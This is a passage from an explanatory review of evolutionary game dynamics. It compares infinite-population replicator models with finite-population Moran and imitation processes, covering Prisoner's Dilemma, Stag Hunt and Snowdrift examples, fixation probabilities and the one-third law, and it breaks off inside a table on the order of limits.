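# Infinite-population approximations in evolutionary game dynamics, and when finite games and finite populations give different results

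## What do infinite-population models assume?

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what others do. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price founded it in the early 1970s. They took the games economists used for rational players and interpreted the payoffs as reproductive success. Players then don't need to reason, because strategies with higher payoffs leave more offspring. The same mathematics applies to culture, where strategies with higher payoffs attract more imitators.

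Most of the theory relies on two simplifications. Modellers usually assign each player its *expected payoff*, the average it would earn over endlessly many games against the current population. A real player has played only a handful of games, and its *realized payoff* is what it earned in them. Modellers also usually assume an infinite population, so chance doesn't affect which strategy grows. Both simplifications are often harmless, but in some games dropping one of them reverses the prediction about whether cooperation survives.

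### Four games

Two players each choose strategy A or strategy B. An A-player gets payoff a against an A-player and b against a B-player, while a B-player gets c against an A-player and d against a B-player. In the study of cooperation, A means cooperating and B means defecting. The kind of game depends on whether defecting gives the higher payoff against a cooperator (c > a) and whether cooperating gives the higher payoff against a defector (b > d). Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, draws the four combinations as the quadrants of a plane. The matrices below come from Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), *Evolutionary game theory*, a review of what happens when the usual assumptions fail.

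| Game | a | b | c | d | Defecting pays against a cooperator | Cooperating pays against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 | no | no |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Harmony | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.01 | no | yes |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but two defectors get 1 each, while two cooperators would get 3 each. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each wants to do what the other does. In Snowdrift, a drift blocks the road between two travellers. Each would like the other to shovel, but would rather shovel than stay stuck. Harmony is a useful control because it contains no conflict, so if cooperation loses in a model of Harmony, the incentives are not the cause.

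### The replicator equation

Let x be the share of A-players in an infinite, well-mixed population, one in which everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else. An A-player then meets another A-player a fraction x of the time and a B-player the rest of the time. The expected payoffs are

π_A = ax + b(1 − x)

π_B = cx + d(1 − x)

and the population average is xπ_A + (1 − x)π_B. The replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978, sets the growth rate of a strategy, per head, equal to its payoff minus that average:

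dx/dt = x[π_A − xπ_A − (1 − x)π_B] = x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B)

Putting in the two payoffs gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(a − c + d − b)x − (d − b)]

Change stops when one of the factors is zero. That happens at x = 0 and x = 1, where only one strategy is left, and also where the square bracket vanishes, which is where both strategies earn the same:

x* = (d − b)/(a − c + d − b)

This point describes a possible population only if it falls between 0 and 1, and for that a − c and d − b must have the same sign. The Prisoner's Dilemma matrix gives x* = −1 and the Harmony matrix gives −24, so neither game has a mixed resting state: defectors take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperators in Harmony, from any mixed start. In Snowdrift x* is 1/3. Below that share cooperators earn more than defectors and above it they earn less, so the population returns to one third from either side. The Stag Hunt has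 x* = 1/2, and there the slope runs the other way. Above one half cooperators earn more and keep growing; below it they die out. (With these particular numbers each strategy earns 3.5 against an opponent who plays both equally often, so neither is risk-dominant, the economists' term for the safer bet.)

Maynard Smith's older test of stability needs no equation of motion. He introduced it in 1972, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* entry. A strategy passes, and is called an *evolutionarily stable strategy* (ESS), if it earns more than any rare mutant once nearly everybody in an infinite population plays it. Against a B mutant, A passes if a > c, or if a = c and b > d; the second condition breaks the tie using the rare encounters with mutants. Defecting is an ESS in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is one in Harmony, and both are in the Stag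 Hunt. In Snowdrift neither pure strategy passes, and the stable outcome is the mixture. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, by Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma result that a lone cooperator earns less than the defectors around it, so selection opposes it.

Roca and colleagues list four assumptions needed to derive the replicator equation. The population is infinite. Individuals meet at random or play everybody, so a strategy's payoff matches its average over the population. There are no mutations, and growth is linear in payoff differences. If the population is finite, a random process must replace the differential equation, and a very small population shows most clearly how such a process works.

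### A population of ten

Suppose four cooperators and six defectors play the Prisoner's Dilemma above, and each individual plays every other once. A cooperator meets three cooperators and six defectors and averages (3 × 3 + 6 × 0)/9 = 1. A defector meets four cooperators and five defectors and averages (4 × 5 + 5 × 1)/9, about 2.78. In an infinite population with the same 40% of cooperators, the averages would be 1.2 and 2.6. The gap is wider in the group of ten because individuals don't play themselves, so each cooperator has one fewer cooperator to play and each defector has one fewer defector.

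*Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) studies games using the *Moran process*, which comes from population genetics.

1. Convert each individual's payoff into fitness, 1 − β + β × payoff. The selection strength β lies between 0, where the game has no effect, and 1, where fitness equals payoff.
2. Choose one individual to reproduce, with probability proportional to fitness.
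3. Choose one of the ten to die, each with probability 1/10, and put the offspring in its place.
4. Work out the payoffs again for the new population and repeat.

With β = 1, the four cooperators have a combined fitness of 4 out of about 20.7, so a cooperator reproduces in 19% of steps. The number of cooperators rises only if a defector also dies, so it rises in 12% of steps, falls in 32% and otherwise stays the same. In the replicator equation, by contrast, the share of cooperators falls continuously. With β = 0.1, increases and decreases are nearly equally likely, at 22% and 26% of steps.

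*Pairwise comparison* describes imitation. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, defined it with these steps:

1. Choose a learner at random.
2. Choose a role model at random.
3. Let the learner copy the role model's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff difference)), where the difference is the role model's payoff minus the learner's.
4. Update the payoffs and repeat.

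Nobody dies in this process, and β can be any positive number. In the same population, a defector draws a cooperator as role model in 24% of steps. With β = 1, it copies that cooperator with probability 0.14, so the number of cooperators rises in 3.5% of steps and falls in 20.5%. Values of β from different papers are not always comparable. Traulsen and colleagues compare total payoffs over all opponents instead of averages, which makes the same β nine times as strong in a population of ten.

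As described, neither process includes mutation, so a strategy that disappears never returns, and eventually all ten individuals play the same one. The *fixation probability* ρ of a mutant is the chance that its descendants or imitators eventually make up the whole population. It can be calculated by comparing the chances that the number of mutants falls or rises by one, at each possible number of mutants. If β = 0, all ten individuals have the same chance of being the one whose strategy survives, so ρ = 1/10. For a population of size N, the neutral benchmark is 1/N. A single cooperator in this Prisoner's Dilemma earns nothing, so its fixation probability under the Moran process is zero when β = 1. For any β between 0 and 1, the probability is positive but below 1/10.

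### What goes to infinity, and what goes to zero

As N grows, both processes approach a deterministic path described by the replicator equation or a similar equation with the same resting points. But population size is only one of several quantities that modellers take to a limit, and the setting a paper calls "the standard one" may combine four or five such limits.

| Quantity | Usual idealization | What the idealization replaces |
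|---|---|---|
| Rounds per match, k | infinite | a limited series of plays with one partner, opening moves included |
| Matches per update, m | infinite, or one match with everybody | results against the few partners a player happened to meet |
| Total games per reproduction, s | infinite | a population where many have not played since the last birth |
| Population size, N | infinite | random rises and falls in the number of each strategy |
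| Mutation rate, μ | zero, or close to zero | a steady arrival of new strategies |
| Selection strength, β | close to zero, sometimes infinite | a moderate response to payoff differences |

A match is one encounter between two players, either a single game or a repeated game of k rounds in which each player can react to the other's earlier moves. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2023), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, let every round lead to another with a fixed probability δ, so a match lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Many other models make the match endless, because strategies that contain a little randomness then have a single well-defined long-run payoff. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) defends this on practical grounds, stating that payoffs come within 95% of their limit in fewer than ten rounds. That cannot hold for all strategies.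 Two players of tit-for-tat each repeat the other's last move. If they start out cooperating and each slips once in ten thousand moves, the error rate in most of Nowak's simulations, they will typically cooperate for thousands of rounds before the first slip, whereas in an endless match they cooperate only half the time.

Playing more rounds with one partner does not reduce the effect of luck in drawing that partner, but playing more matches does. Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2009), in *Random matching in adaptive dynamics*, describe two usual ways to remove this luck. Either each agent plays every other agent exactly once between strategy revisions, or pairs form at random infinitely many times. Under both assumptions, every agent faces the true mix of strategies. They find neither assumption compelling as stated and think the better defence is that the neglected noise is small, which leaves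 open whether small noise has a small effect. With a single one-shot match each, a cooperator in the population of ten earns either 3 or 0, never its expected payoff of 1. Nowak's matches are endless, but in most of his simulations each individual picks just one partner and so plays two matches on average, including those in which others pick it.

*Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics* (2006), an earlier paper by Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, uses s for the number of games played between births. In its model, s random pairs play, one individual reproduces, and all payoffs are reset to zero. In a population of N, the average player takes part in 2s/N games between births. Five games among ten individuals give an average of one each, while five games among a thousand leave at least 990 with none. A value of s therefore means little without N. When s is infinite, all individuals receive their expected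 payoffs.

A finite N has two effects, which shrink at different rates as N grows. First, individuals don't play against themselves. This shifts the Stag Hunt threshold by a fixed number of individuals, which is two for the matrix above, according to a formula from Traulsen and colleagues. Cooperators break even at seven instead of five in a population of ten, and at 502 instead of 500 in a population of a thousand. Second, chance affects who reproduces or copies whom. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* says small-group effects start to become negligible at about six individuals, and treats a few tens as close to infinite. Six looks too low, given that the threshold in a population of ten is seven instead of five. Even a few tens may be enough to approximate payoffs but not to predict the fate of a single mutant, which chance can wipe out in a population of any size.

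Without mutation, the final population depends on the initial one. When mutation is very rare but not absent, each mutant strategy takes over or vanishes before the next one appears, so the population is nearly always uniform and a modeller needs only the fixation probabilities. Glynatsi and colleagues work mainly in that limit. Nowak instead uses a thousand individuals and a mutation rate of 1%, which gives about ten mutants at every update.

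Under weak selection, when the selection strength β is close to zero, payoffs only slightly bias an otherwise random walk, and the formulas become simple enough to solve by hand. As β goes to infinity in pairwise comparison, a learner always copies a role model who earned more and never one who earned less, however small the difference.

The word "round" is confusing because it has three meanings in this literature. For biologists who study reciprocity, including Glynatsi and colleagues, a round is one play inside a repeated game with the same partner. For economists such as Ellison and colleagues, it is one random matching of the population, with new partners the next time. A thousand rounds average out the effects of chance in who meets whom only in the economists' sense, because the biologists' rounds are all played with the same partner. *The importance of selection rate in the evolution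 of cooperation* uses "round" for a batch of s games between two births. It is clearer to keep "round" for the biologists' meaning and to call the economists' rounds "matches".

The effects of finite games and finite populations can also occur separately. The ten individuals above each played everybody, so their realized payoffs equalled their expected ones even though the population was tiny. In an infinite population where everyone plays one match, the average payoff of each strategy is exact, but every learner still compares its own single result with somebody else's. We therefore need to ask separately when expected payoffs can safely replace realized ones and when an infinite population can safely replace a finite one.

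## How long does a large population follow the replicator equation?

The replicator equation gives a single path from each starting point, but two runs of a finite population from the same start can take different paths and end with different strategies. If everybody still plays everybody else, only the size of the population matters. We can then calculate the random deviation from the replicator path by finding the randomness in one update and adding it up over many updates.

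### Drift and noise

As before, x is the share of A-players. Write Δ for the payoff difference π_A − π_B. Under pairwise comparison, the number of A-players rises by one when a B-player copies an A-player and falls by one in the opposite case. The two probabilities are

T⁺ = x(1 − x) / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

T⁻ = x(1 − x) / (1 + exp(βΔ))

Each change moves x by 1/N, so the average change per update is (T⁺ − T⁻)/N. A generation is N updates, which gives each individual one chance to revise on average. The average change per generation is therefore T⁺ − T⁻, which no longer contains N. The change in one update has a variance of roughly (T⁺ + T⁻)/N², so the variance over a generation is roughly (T⁺ + T⁻)/N. The typical size of the random part is the square root of this variance, which shrinks only as 1/√N.

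Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, derive the same result more carefully. They start from the probability P(i) of finding exactly i A-players, which changes in one update by

P(i − 1)T⁺(i − 1) + P(i + 1)T⁻(i + 1) − P(i)[T⁺(i) + T⁻(i)]

The first two terms are arrivals from the neighbouring states and the last is departures. They then treat P as a smooth function of x and expand everything in powers of 1/N. The largest terms cancel. The terms of order 1/N move the whole distribution at speed T⁺ − T⁻, and the terms of order 1/N² spread it out. Dropping everything smaller leaves

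dx/dt = (T⁺ − T⁻) + √((T⁺ + T⁻)/N) · ξ

where ξ is white noise, a random push with mean zero that is independent from one moment to the next. Physicists call the first term drift. Biologists call it selection and use "drift" for the second term, so "drift" below always means the first and "noise" the second.

For pairwise comparison, T⁺ + T⁻ is x(1 − x), so the noise doesn't depend on the game. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2012) show in *Stochastic differential equations for evolutionary dynamics with demographic noise and mutations* that this holds whenever the chance of A copying B and the chance of B copying A add up to a constant. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with 40% cooperators and β = 1, the noise is 0.15 per generation for ten individuals, 0.05 for a hundred and 0.005 for ten thousand. The drift is about −0.17 in the group of ten and −0.145 in a very large population. Chance therefore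 affects the group of ten nearly as much as selection does, while among ten thousand the effect of selection is about thirty times stronger.

These figures are for fixed β as N grows. When selection is weak, the drift term is proportional to β, so selection takes on the order of 1/β generations to change strategy frequencies appreciably. Over that time, noise accumulates a variance of order 1/(βN). A population of one million with β equal to one millionth is therefore too small to follow the replicator equation closely, because βN is only 1.

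### Two deterministic equations

As N goes to infinity the noise vanishes and dx/dt = T⁺ − T⁻ remains. With the copying rule above, this is

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(βΔ/2)

The function tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 as x grows. Under weak selection, the equation is therefore approximately the replicator equation multiplied by β/2. Under strong selection, it has the same rest points and direction of change as the replicator equation, but the speed of change increases less than proportionally with a large payoff advantage.

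Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, obtained the replicator equation exactly, up to a constant speed, by using a linear rule. Their learner copies with probability one half, plus β/2 times the payoff difference divided by the largest possible difference. For the Moran process they obtained something else:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B) / (Γ + π̄), with Γ = (1 − β)/β

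where π̄ is the average payoff in the population. This is the *adjusted replicator equation*, which Maynard Smith had proposed in 1982. The division appears because an individual's chance of reproducing in the Moran process depends on its fitness relative to everybody's. Add 10 to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the replicator equation doesn't change, but with β = 1 and 40% cooperators the adjusted equation runs about six times more slowly.

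In a single population with two strategies, dividing the right-hand side of the replicator equation by a positive number only changes the speed. Traulsen and colleagues simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma among 200 individuals, starting from 10% defectors, and defection took over faster under the Moran process than under the linear rule. When they varied the population size N, the gap between the average simulated share of defectors and the share predicted by the corresponding equation shrank in proportion to 1/N.

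With two interacting populations, the division in the adjusted replicator equation can change the outcome. An example is Richard Dawkins's Battle of the Sexes, in which males are faithful or philandering and females are coy or fast. Faithful males do better when females are coy, fast females do better when males are faithful, philandering males do better when females are fast, and coy females do better when males philander. Under the replicator equation, the shares circle forever around the point where each population is evenly split. The adjusted equation divides the male and female rates of change by different amounts, and the shares spiral into that point.

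Traulsen and colleagues found that, with the linear rule, a population's path spirals outwards at every finite N. Under the Moran process, it spirals outwards on average below a critical population size and inwards above it, even though individuals follow the same rule in both cases. The critical size falls as selection gets stronger. Closed orbits are especially easy to disrupt because the deterministic dynamics never pull a population back to its original orbit, so every random push has a lasting effect.

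### A guarantee for a fixed time span

The expansion in 1/N suggests that large populations stay near the deterministic path, but it doesn't say how likely they are to leave it. Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, proved a bound for a broad class of updating rules. Fix a time span T, and let D be the largest gap between the random path and the deterministic one during that time. For one population with two strategies, once N is large enough,

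Pr(D ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−ε²cN)

For any fixed tolerance ε, the probability of straying that far falls at least exponentially in N. The constant c depends on the time span:

c = exp(−2λT) / (8T(√2 + F)²)

F is the largest size of the drift, and λ measures how sharply the drift can change between neighbouring population states. The proof first shows that the accumulated noise is exponentially unlikely to become large, because it is a sum of random deviations that each average zero. It then shows that an early error can grow, since deterministic paths that start close together may separate, but only by a factor of at most exp(λT).

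That factor makes the bound very pessimistic over long periods. In the Snowdrift game from the first section with β = 1, λ is about 0.76. Over one generation, the bound on the probability of a deviation of five percentage points is roughly one in ten for a population of 100,000 and below one in 100 billion for a million. Over ten generations, the bound gives no information until the population reaches about 200 billion. Real deviations are far smaller than the bound suggests, especially near a stable resting point, where the drift corrects errors instead of magnifying them. The theorem is useful because it shows that the probability of a given deviation falls at least exponentially as the population grows, not because of the constant in the bound.

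The theorem fixes T first and then lets N grow. If N is fixed and T grows instead, c goes to zero, and the bound eventually exceeds 1 and becomes uninformative. No proof could extend the theorem to unlimited time for imitation without mutation, because the population eventually ends up with a single strategy. Benaïm and Weibull show that this happens with probability one, whatever the game and however large N is, if nobody ever switches to a strategy that has disappeared and any strategy that some but not all individuals use has a positive chance of losing a user.

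They also prove that a population that starts close to an attractor of the deterministic equation stays nearby for an average time that grows at least exponentially with N. An attractor is a state or set of states that draws in all nearby paths. The equation can therefore approximate the population closely for a very long time and still give the wrong final state.

### Coexistence in the Snowdrift game

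The replicator equation predicts that the share of cooperators in the Snowdrift game will stay at one third forever. In a group of ten with three cooperators, cooperation ends if each of the next three updates removes one cooperator. With β = 1, the probability of this is about 1 in 3,200. Such a run is unlikely at any given moment, but the chance that one has occurred grows with the number of updates.

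How long coexistence lasts depends mostly on how unlikely a large population is to lose its cooperators. It must go from N/3 cooperators to none while selection favours cooperators all the way. Under pairwise comparison, a step that adds a cooperator is exp(βΔ) times as likely as one that removes a cooperator. The cooperators' payoff advantage Δ rises from 0 at the resting point to 1 when they are nearly gone, so it averages one half over the N/3 steps. Multiplying the odds of these steps gives a factor of about exp(−βN/6). Losing the defectors instead takes 2N/3 steps against an average payoff difference of 1, which gives a factor of exp(−2βN/3). This factor is so much smaller that coexistence nearly always ends in defection. Even in the group of ten, cooperators starting with three members take over in only about one run in 1,500.

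Traulsen and Hauert give an exact formula for the average time until one strategy is left. For the Snowdrift matrix under pairwise comparison, it yields these times in generations:

| Population size N | Cooperators at the start | No selection (β = 0) | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11 | 13 |
| 20 | 7 | 25 | 58 |
| 50 | 17 | 63 | 4,000 |
| 100 | 33 | 126 | 10 million |
| 200 | 67 | 254 | 120 trillion |

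In a population of ten, coexistence lasts only two generations longer with selection than it would by pure chance. In a population of two hundred, it lasts 120 trillion generations, which is over 300 billion years at one generation a day. The exponent depends on βN, so weaker selection needs a correspondingly larger population to maintain the mixture. For example, a thousand individuals with β = 0.1 have the same leading exponent as a hundred with β = 1.

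Assaf and Mobilia (2010), in *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, derived formulas for these times that work well beyond weak selection. Their formula for pairwise comparison has the same exponent, βN/6 in this game, but includes games that individuals play against themselves. For N = 100, this adds only one opponent in a hundred, but it roughly doubles the time, to about 22 million generations, because the time depends exponentially on the payoffs.

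They also found that the drift-and-noise equation becomes inaccurate for rare events when selection is not weak. In the Snowdrift game with β = 1, the equation gives an exponent of 0.160N instead of 0.167N for the time until a strategy is lost. The predicted time is therefore too short by a factor of nearly four at N = 200 and several hundred at N = 1,000. The equation describes ordinary fluctuations well, but losing a strategy takes a long run of steps against the drift, and the effects of the terms dropped from the expansion add up along the way.

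Before it loses a strategy, the population fluctuates around its resting point by about √(N/3) individuals when β = 1, or about six individuals when N = 100. The drift removes most of a small deviation within a few generations. Assaf and Mobilia show that once the population has settled, its chance of losing a strategy per generation is nearly constant. Waiting times therefore vary widely. At N = 50, about one population in ten loses its cooperators within 420 generations, although the average is 4,000.

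The time to fixation also may not grow exponentially with N until N is large enough. In *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, Antal and Scheuring computed fixation times under the Moran process for games in which one strategy has only a slight advantage when rare. In some small populations, a single mutant that took over did so faster than it would have by pure chance, and the exponential growth appeared only at larger N. The 2012 paper by Traulsen and colleagues has a similar example with three strategies, a rock-paper-scissors game with a weakly attracting mixture, in which one simulated population of a thousand lost two strategies within 400 generations.

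### Which predictions about the future hold

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the replicator equation correctly predicts both the path and the final state, unless defectors start out so rare that chance eliminates them. If the descendants of a single mutant defector do take over, they do so quickly. For the Moran process with β = 1, the leading term in Antal and Scheuring's formula gives a takeover time of 2.5 ln N generations, which is about 12 generations for a population of a hundred and 35 for a million.

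The Stag Hunt has two possible final states, and the replicator equation correctly predicts which one the population reaches unless it starts close to the threshold between them. Under pairwise comparison with β = 1, a population of 10,000 that starts with 4,900 cooperators, slightly below the threshold, still reaches full cooperation by chance about 7% of the time. With 4,800 cooperators, this happens about 0.2% of the time. The uncertain region is around √N individuals wide, so its share of the population shrinks toward zero as N grows.

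In Snowdrift, the replicator equation gets the final state wrong. It correctly predicts the direction of change and the mixture that the population reaches within a few dozen generations. But the population eventually leaves that mixture, and the equation doesn't indicate whether this takes fifty generations or a hundred trillion.

Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, ask in general when the two kinds of model agree about the long run. They compare the replicator equation with the probability that A eventually takes over a large Moran population, as a function of A's starting share. For this probability to reflect a stable mixture, it should be nearly the same for all starting shares that lead to the mixture, and strictly between 0 and 1. The starting share would then have stopped affecting the outcome before chance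 determined which type took over.

For two-player games with a stable mixture, they prove that this pattern survives the limit of large N only if the mixture is exactly half and half. The Snowdrift calculation shows why. The two routes out of coexistence have exponents of βN/6 and 2βN/3, and even a small gap between two such exponents makes one route overwhelmingly more likely as N grows. The exponents are equal only when the mixture is half and half. With a resting point at one third, A's chance of winning goes to zero from every mixed start, so a large Snowdrift population has the same eventual winner as a Prisoner's Dilemma, where defectors dominate from the beginning. A Moran process can meet their condition at a different mixture only if its games have at least three players, and possibly many more.

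Chalub and Souza's result concerns only final outcomes, not how long a population takes to reach them. In practice, the two games differ in how long this takes. Defectors take over a population of a hundred in the Prisoner's Dilemma in about a dozen generations, while a hundred Snowdrift players need ten million generations to reach their final state. For a Snowdrift population of that size, the permanent mixture predicted by the replicator equation describes anything observable better than the correct final state does. This is not true for twenty individuals or for very weak selection. Playing only a few games between births can also destroy coexistence, for reasons unrelated to population size.

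N must also stay constant for the population to be certain to end with one strategy. *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) reports simulations of coexistence games in growing populations. When growth was fast enough, the noise shrank so quickly that in some runs neither strategy ever disappeared.

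## How does a mutant's chance of taking over change as the population grows?

The replicator equation approximates populations in which both strategies are already common. But a new strategy starts with a single individual, and its chance of taking over depends on how likely its numbers are to fall rather than rise at each step.

### From single steps to a takeover

Let φ(i) be the probability that A eventually takes over from a population with i A-players, so φ(0) = 0 and φ(N) = 1. Updates that leave i unchanged don't matter. When i does change, it rises or falls in proportion to T⁺(i) and T⁻(i), which gives

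φ(i) = [T⁺(i)φ(i + 1) + T⁻(i)φ(i − 1)] / [T⁺(i) + T⁻(i)]

or, rearranged,

φ(i + 1) − φ(i) = γ(i)[φ(i) − φ(i − 1)], with γ(i) = T⁻(i)/T⁺(i)

The first A-player raises the chance of a takeover from zero to ρ, the fixation probability. The second adds γ(1)ρ, the third adds γ(1)γ(2)ρ, and so on. All N contributions must add up to 1, so

ρ = 1 / [1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)⋯γ(N − 1)]

Taylor and colleagues use this formula for the Moran process, but it holds for any process in which i changes by at most one at a time. Without selection, every γ is 1, so each of the N terms in the bracket is 1 and ρ is the neutral benchmark 1/N.

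### A constant advantage or disadvantage

Suppose A always has r times the fitness of B, whatever the mix. In the Moran process every γ is then 1/r, and the bracket is a geometric series:

ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − r^(−N))

| Relative fitness r | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 1 (neutral) | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 3 in a million | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |

A mutant with a 10% advantage (r = 1.1) fails ten times out of eleven, and a larger population hardly changes that. Most failures happen while the mutant has only a few descendants. Once there are fifty, the chance that they all disappear is below 1%, however many residents remain. So when r is above 1, ρ approaches 1 − 1/r as N grows. When r is below 1, ρ is approximately (1/r − 1)r^N, which shrinks as N grows but never reaches zero. With r = 0.9, each additional resident cuts the mutant's chance by about 10%.

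### Payoffs that depend on the mix

In a game, γ changes with i. Write Δ(i) for the A-players' average payoff minus the B-players' when there are i A-players. Under pairwise comparison γ(i) = exp(−βΔ(i)), so multiplying the ratios means adding up the payoff differences:

ρ = 1 / [1 + Σ exp(−β(Δ(1) + … + Δ(k)))], summed over k from 1 to N − 1

Wu, García and colleagues (2013) point out in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* that this exactly exponential ratio is a special property of the copying rule. Other S-shaped rules look almost the same on a graph but do not give an exactly exponential ratio.

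If mutants do better than residents at every mutant share of the population, the first few terms dominate the sum, as they do with constant fitness. For large N, only the payoffs when mutants are rare matter. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector among many cooperators earns 5 and the cooperators earn 3. With β = 1, the defector's chance of taking over approaches 1 − 3/5 = 40% under the Moran process and 1 − exp(−2) = 86% under pairwise comparison. The updating rule strongly affects this probability, but not whether it stays positive as N grows.

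In a coordination game with a = 6, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 3, everyone earns 6 if all play A and 3 if all play B, so A is the efficient strategy. Against an opponent who plays each half the time, A earns 3 and B earns 4, so B is risk-dominant. In a large population where a share x plays A, A's payoff minus B's is 4x − 3, which is negative when x is below the threshold x* = 3/4.

An A mutant's descendants must grow against selection all the way to that threshold. Their disadvantage falls steadily from 3 to 0 over 3N/4 steps, so it adds up to the area of a triangle, ½ × ¾ × 3 = 9/8, multiplied by N. Apart from a factor that varies much more slowly with N, the fixation probability is

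ρ_A ≈ exp(−9βN/8)

A B mutant among A-players has a much shorter climb. Its disadvantage starts at 1 and disappears when B reaches a quarter of the population, giving ½ × ¼ × 1 = 1/8 and a fixation probability that falls as exp(−βN/8). With β = 0.1, the exact formula gives these values:

| N | One A among B-players | One B among A-players | Neutral, 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 13.5% | 10% |
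| 20 | 0.69% | 6.9% | 5% |
| 50 | 0.013% | 2.5% | 2% |
| 100 | 1 in 3.4 million | 0.86% | 1% |
| 200 | 1 in 390 billion | 0.17% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁵¹ | 1 in 30 million | 0.1% |

### What "cannot invade" means

In an infinite population, neither mutant can invade, because each earns less than the residents while it is rare. In a finite population, each mutant's chance of taking over therefore falls exponentially toward zero as N grows, at a rate set by the payoffs and β. In a population of ten, the A mutant still takes over about once in 27 attempts. Whether a chance of one in 3.4 million matters depends on how many mutants appear over the long run.

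In populations of up to about 80, a B mutant is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant, even though both A and B are evolutionarily stable in the infinite-population model. In a population of ten, a lone B-player earns 5 and each A-player earns 5.33, so selection initially opposes B. But this disadvantage is small and soon disappears as B spreads, after which B's payoff advantage grows to more than 3.

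Nowak and colleagues show that, for fixed payoffs and a fixed β above zero, a mutant that earns less than the residents when rare has a fixation probability that goes to zero as N grows. But no population size is large enough for all games. Suppose b < d, so that a lone mutant earns less than the residents, while c is zero and a is very large. Two mutants then earn so much from each other that they almost certainly take over, so fixation depends on whether the number of mutants first rises to two or falls to zero. In a large population with β = 1, the fixation probability is close to b/(b + d). A mutant that at first earns half as much as the residents can therefore take over about a third of the time.

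A mutant can also invade easily but have little chance of taking over a large population. In Snowdrift, a lone cooperator earns 1 while the defectors around it earn almost nothing, so it can invade, as an infinite-population model correctly predicts. Under pairwise comparison with β = 1, its descendants establish themselves about 63% of the time in a large population. The population then settles at about one third cooperators, and the chance that they later replace every defector falls as exp(−βN/2).

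A mutant can exceed the neutral benchmark and still rarely take over. In the table, selection "favours" the B mutant at N = 50 because it takes over 2.5% of the time, compared with 2% for a neutral mutant.

### The one-third law

If β is close to zero, a simple rule determines which side of 1/N a mutant falls on. Each exponential in the formula for ρ is then approximately 1 − β(Δ(1) + … + Δ(k)). The payoff difference Δ(1) appears in all N − 1 of these terms, Δ(2) in N − 2 of them, and Δ(i) in N − i. Hence

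ρ ≈ 1/N + (β/N²) Σ (N − i)Δ(i)

The payoffs when mutants are few affect a mutant's chance of taking over most, because a neutral population that starts with one mutant visits states with few mutants more often than states with many. On average, it visits the state with i mutants 2(N − i)/N times before one type disappears.

With these weights, the average number of mutants is (N + 1)/3. Because Δ(i) changes linearly with i, its weighted sum is positive exactly when Δ is positive at that average. Under weak selection, a mutant beats the neutral benchmark if its strategy earns more than the residents' when (N + 1)/3 individuals play it. Writing out the payoffs gives the condition that Nowak and colleagues published in 2004:

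a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4)

For N = 2 it reduces to b > c. With only two individuals, each strategy meets only the other, and what counts is who gets more out of that one encounter. For large N it becomes

a + 2b > c + 2d

In a coordination game, this condition is equivalent to x* < 1/3, hence the name *one-third law*. The B mutant above meets this condition with a threshold of 1/4, but the A mutant does not, since its threshold is 3/4. The Stag Hunt's threshold is 1/2, so selection opposes both a lone cooperator among defectors and a lone defector among cooperators. Nowak (2006), in *Games in Finite Populations*, notes that selection opposes both mutants whenever the threshold lies between 1/3 and 2/3.

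The law also applies to games that are not coordination games. Snowdrift's stable mixture happens to lie at exactly one third, where the two sides of the large-N condition are equal, so the finite-N condition is needed to tell whether selection favours a lone cooperator taking over. Its chance is about (1 − 2β)/N, slightly below neutral at every population size, although it can invade any large population of defectors. In the Harmony game from the first section, weak selection opposes a lone cooperator in populations of up to four and favours it in larger ones. Nowak and colleagues applied the condition to repeated games, showing that a single tit-for-tat player can replace defectors with more than neutral probability.

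### Weak selection and large populations

By the one-third law, a B mutant in a large population is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant. In the table, where β = 0.1, its chance is lower than a neutral mutant's at N = 100 and far lower at N = 1,000. Both results are correct, because the law is derived by letting β go to zero before N goes to infinity.

Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size in evolutionary game theory*, define the two orders precisely. If weak selection comes first, a claim needs to hold for every sufficiently large N once β is small enough, and "small enough" may depend on N. If the large population comes first, the claim needs to hold for every sufficiently small β once N is large enough, and "large enough" may depend on β. They illustrate the difference with constant relative fitness r = 1 + s:

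| Order of limits | Fixation probability for s > 0 | For s < 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak selection first | 1/N + s/2 | 1/N + s/2 |
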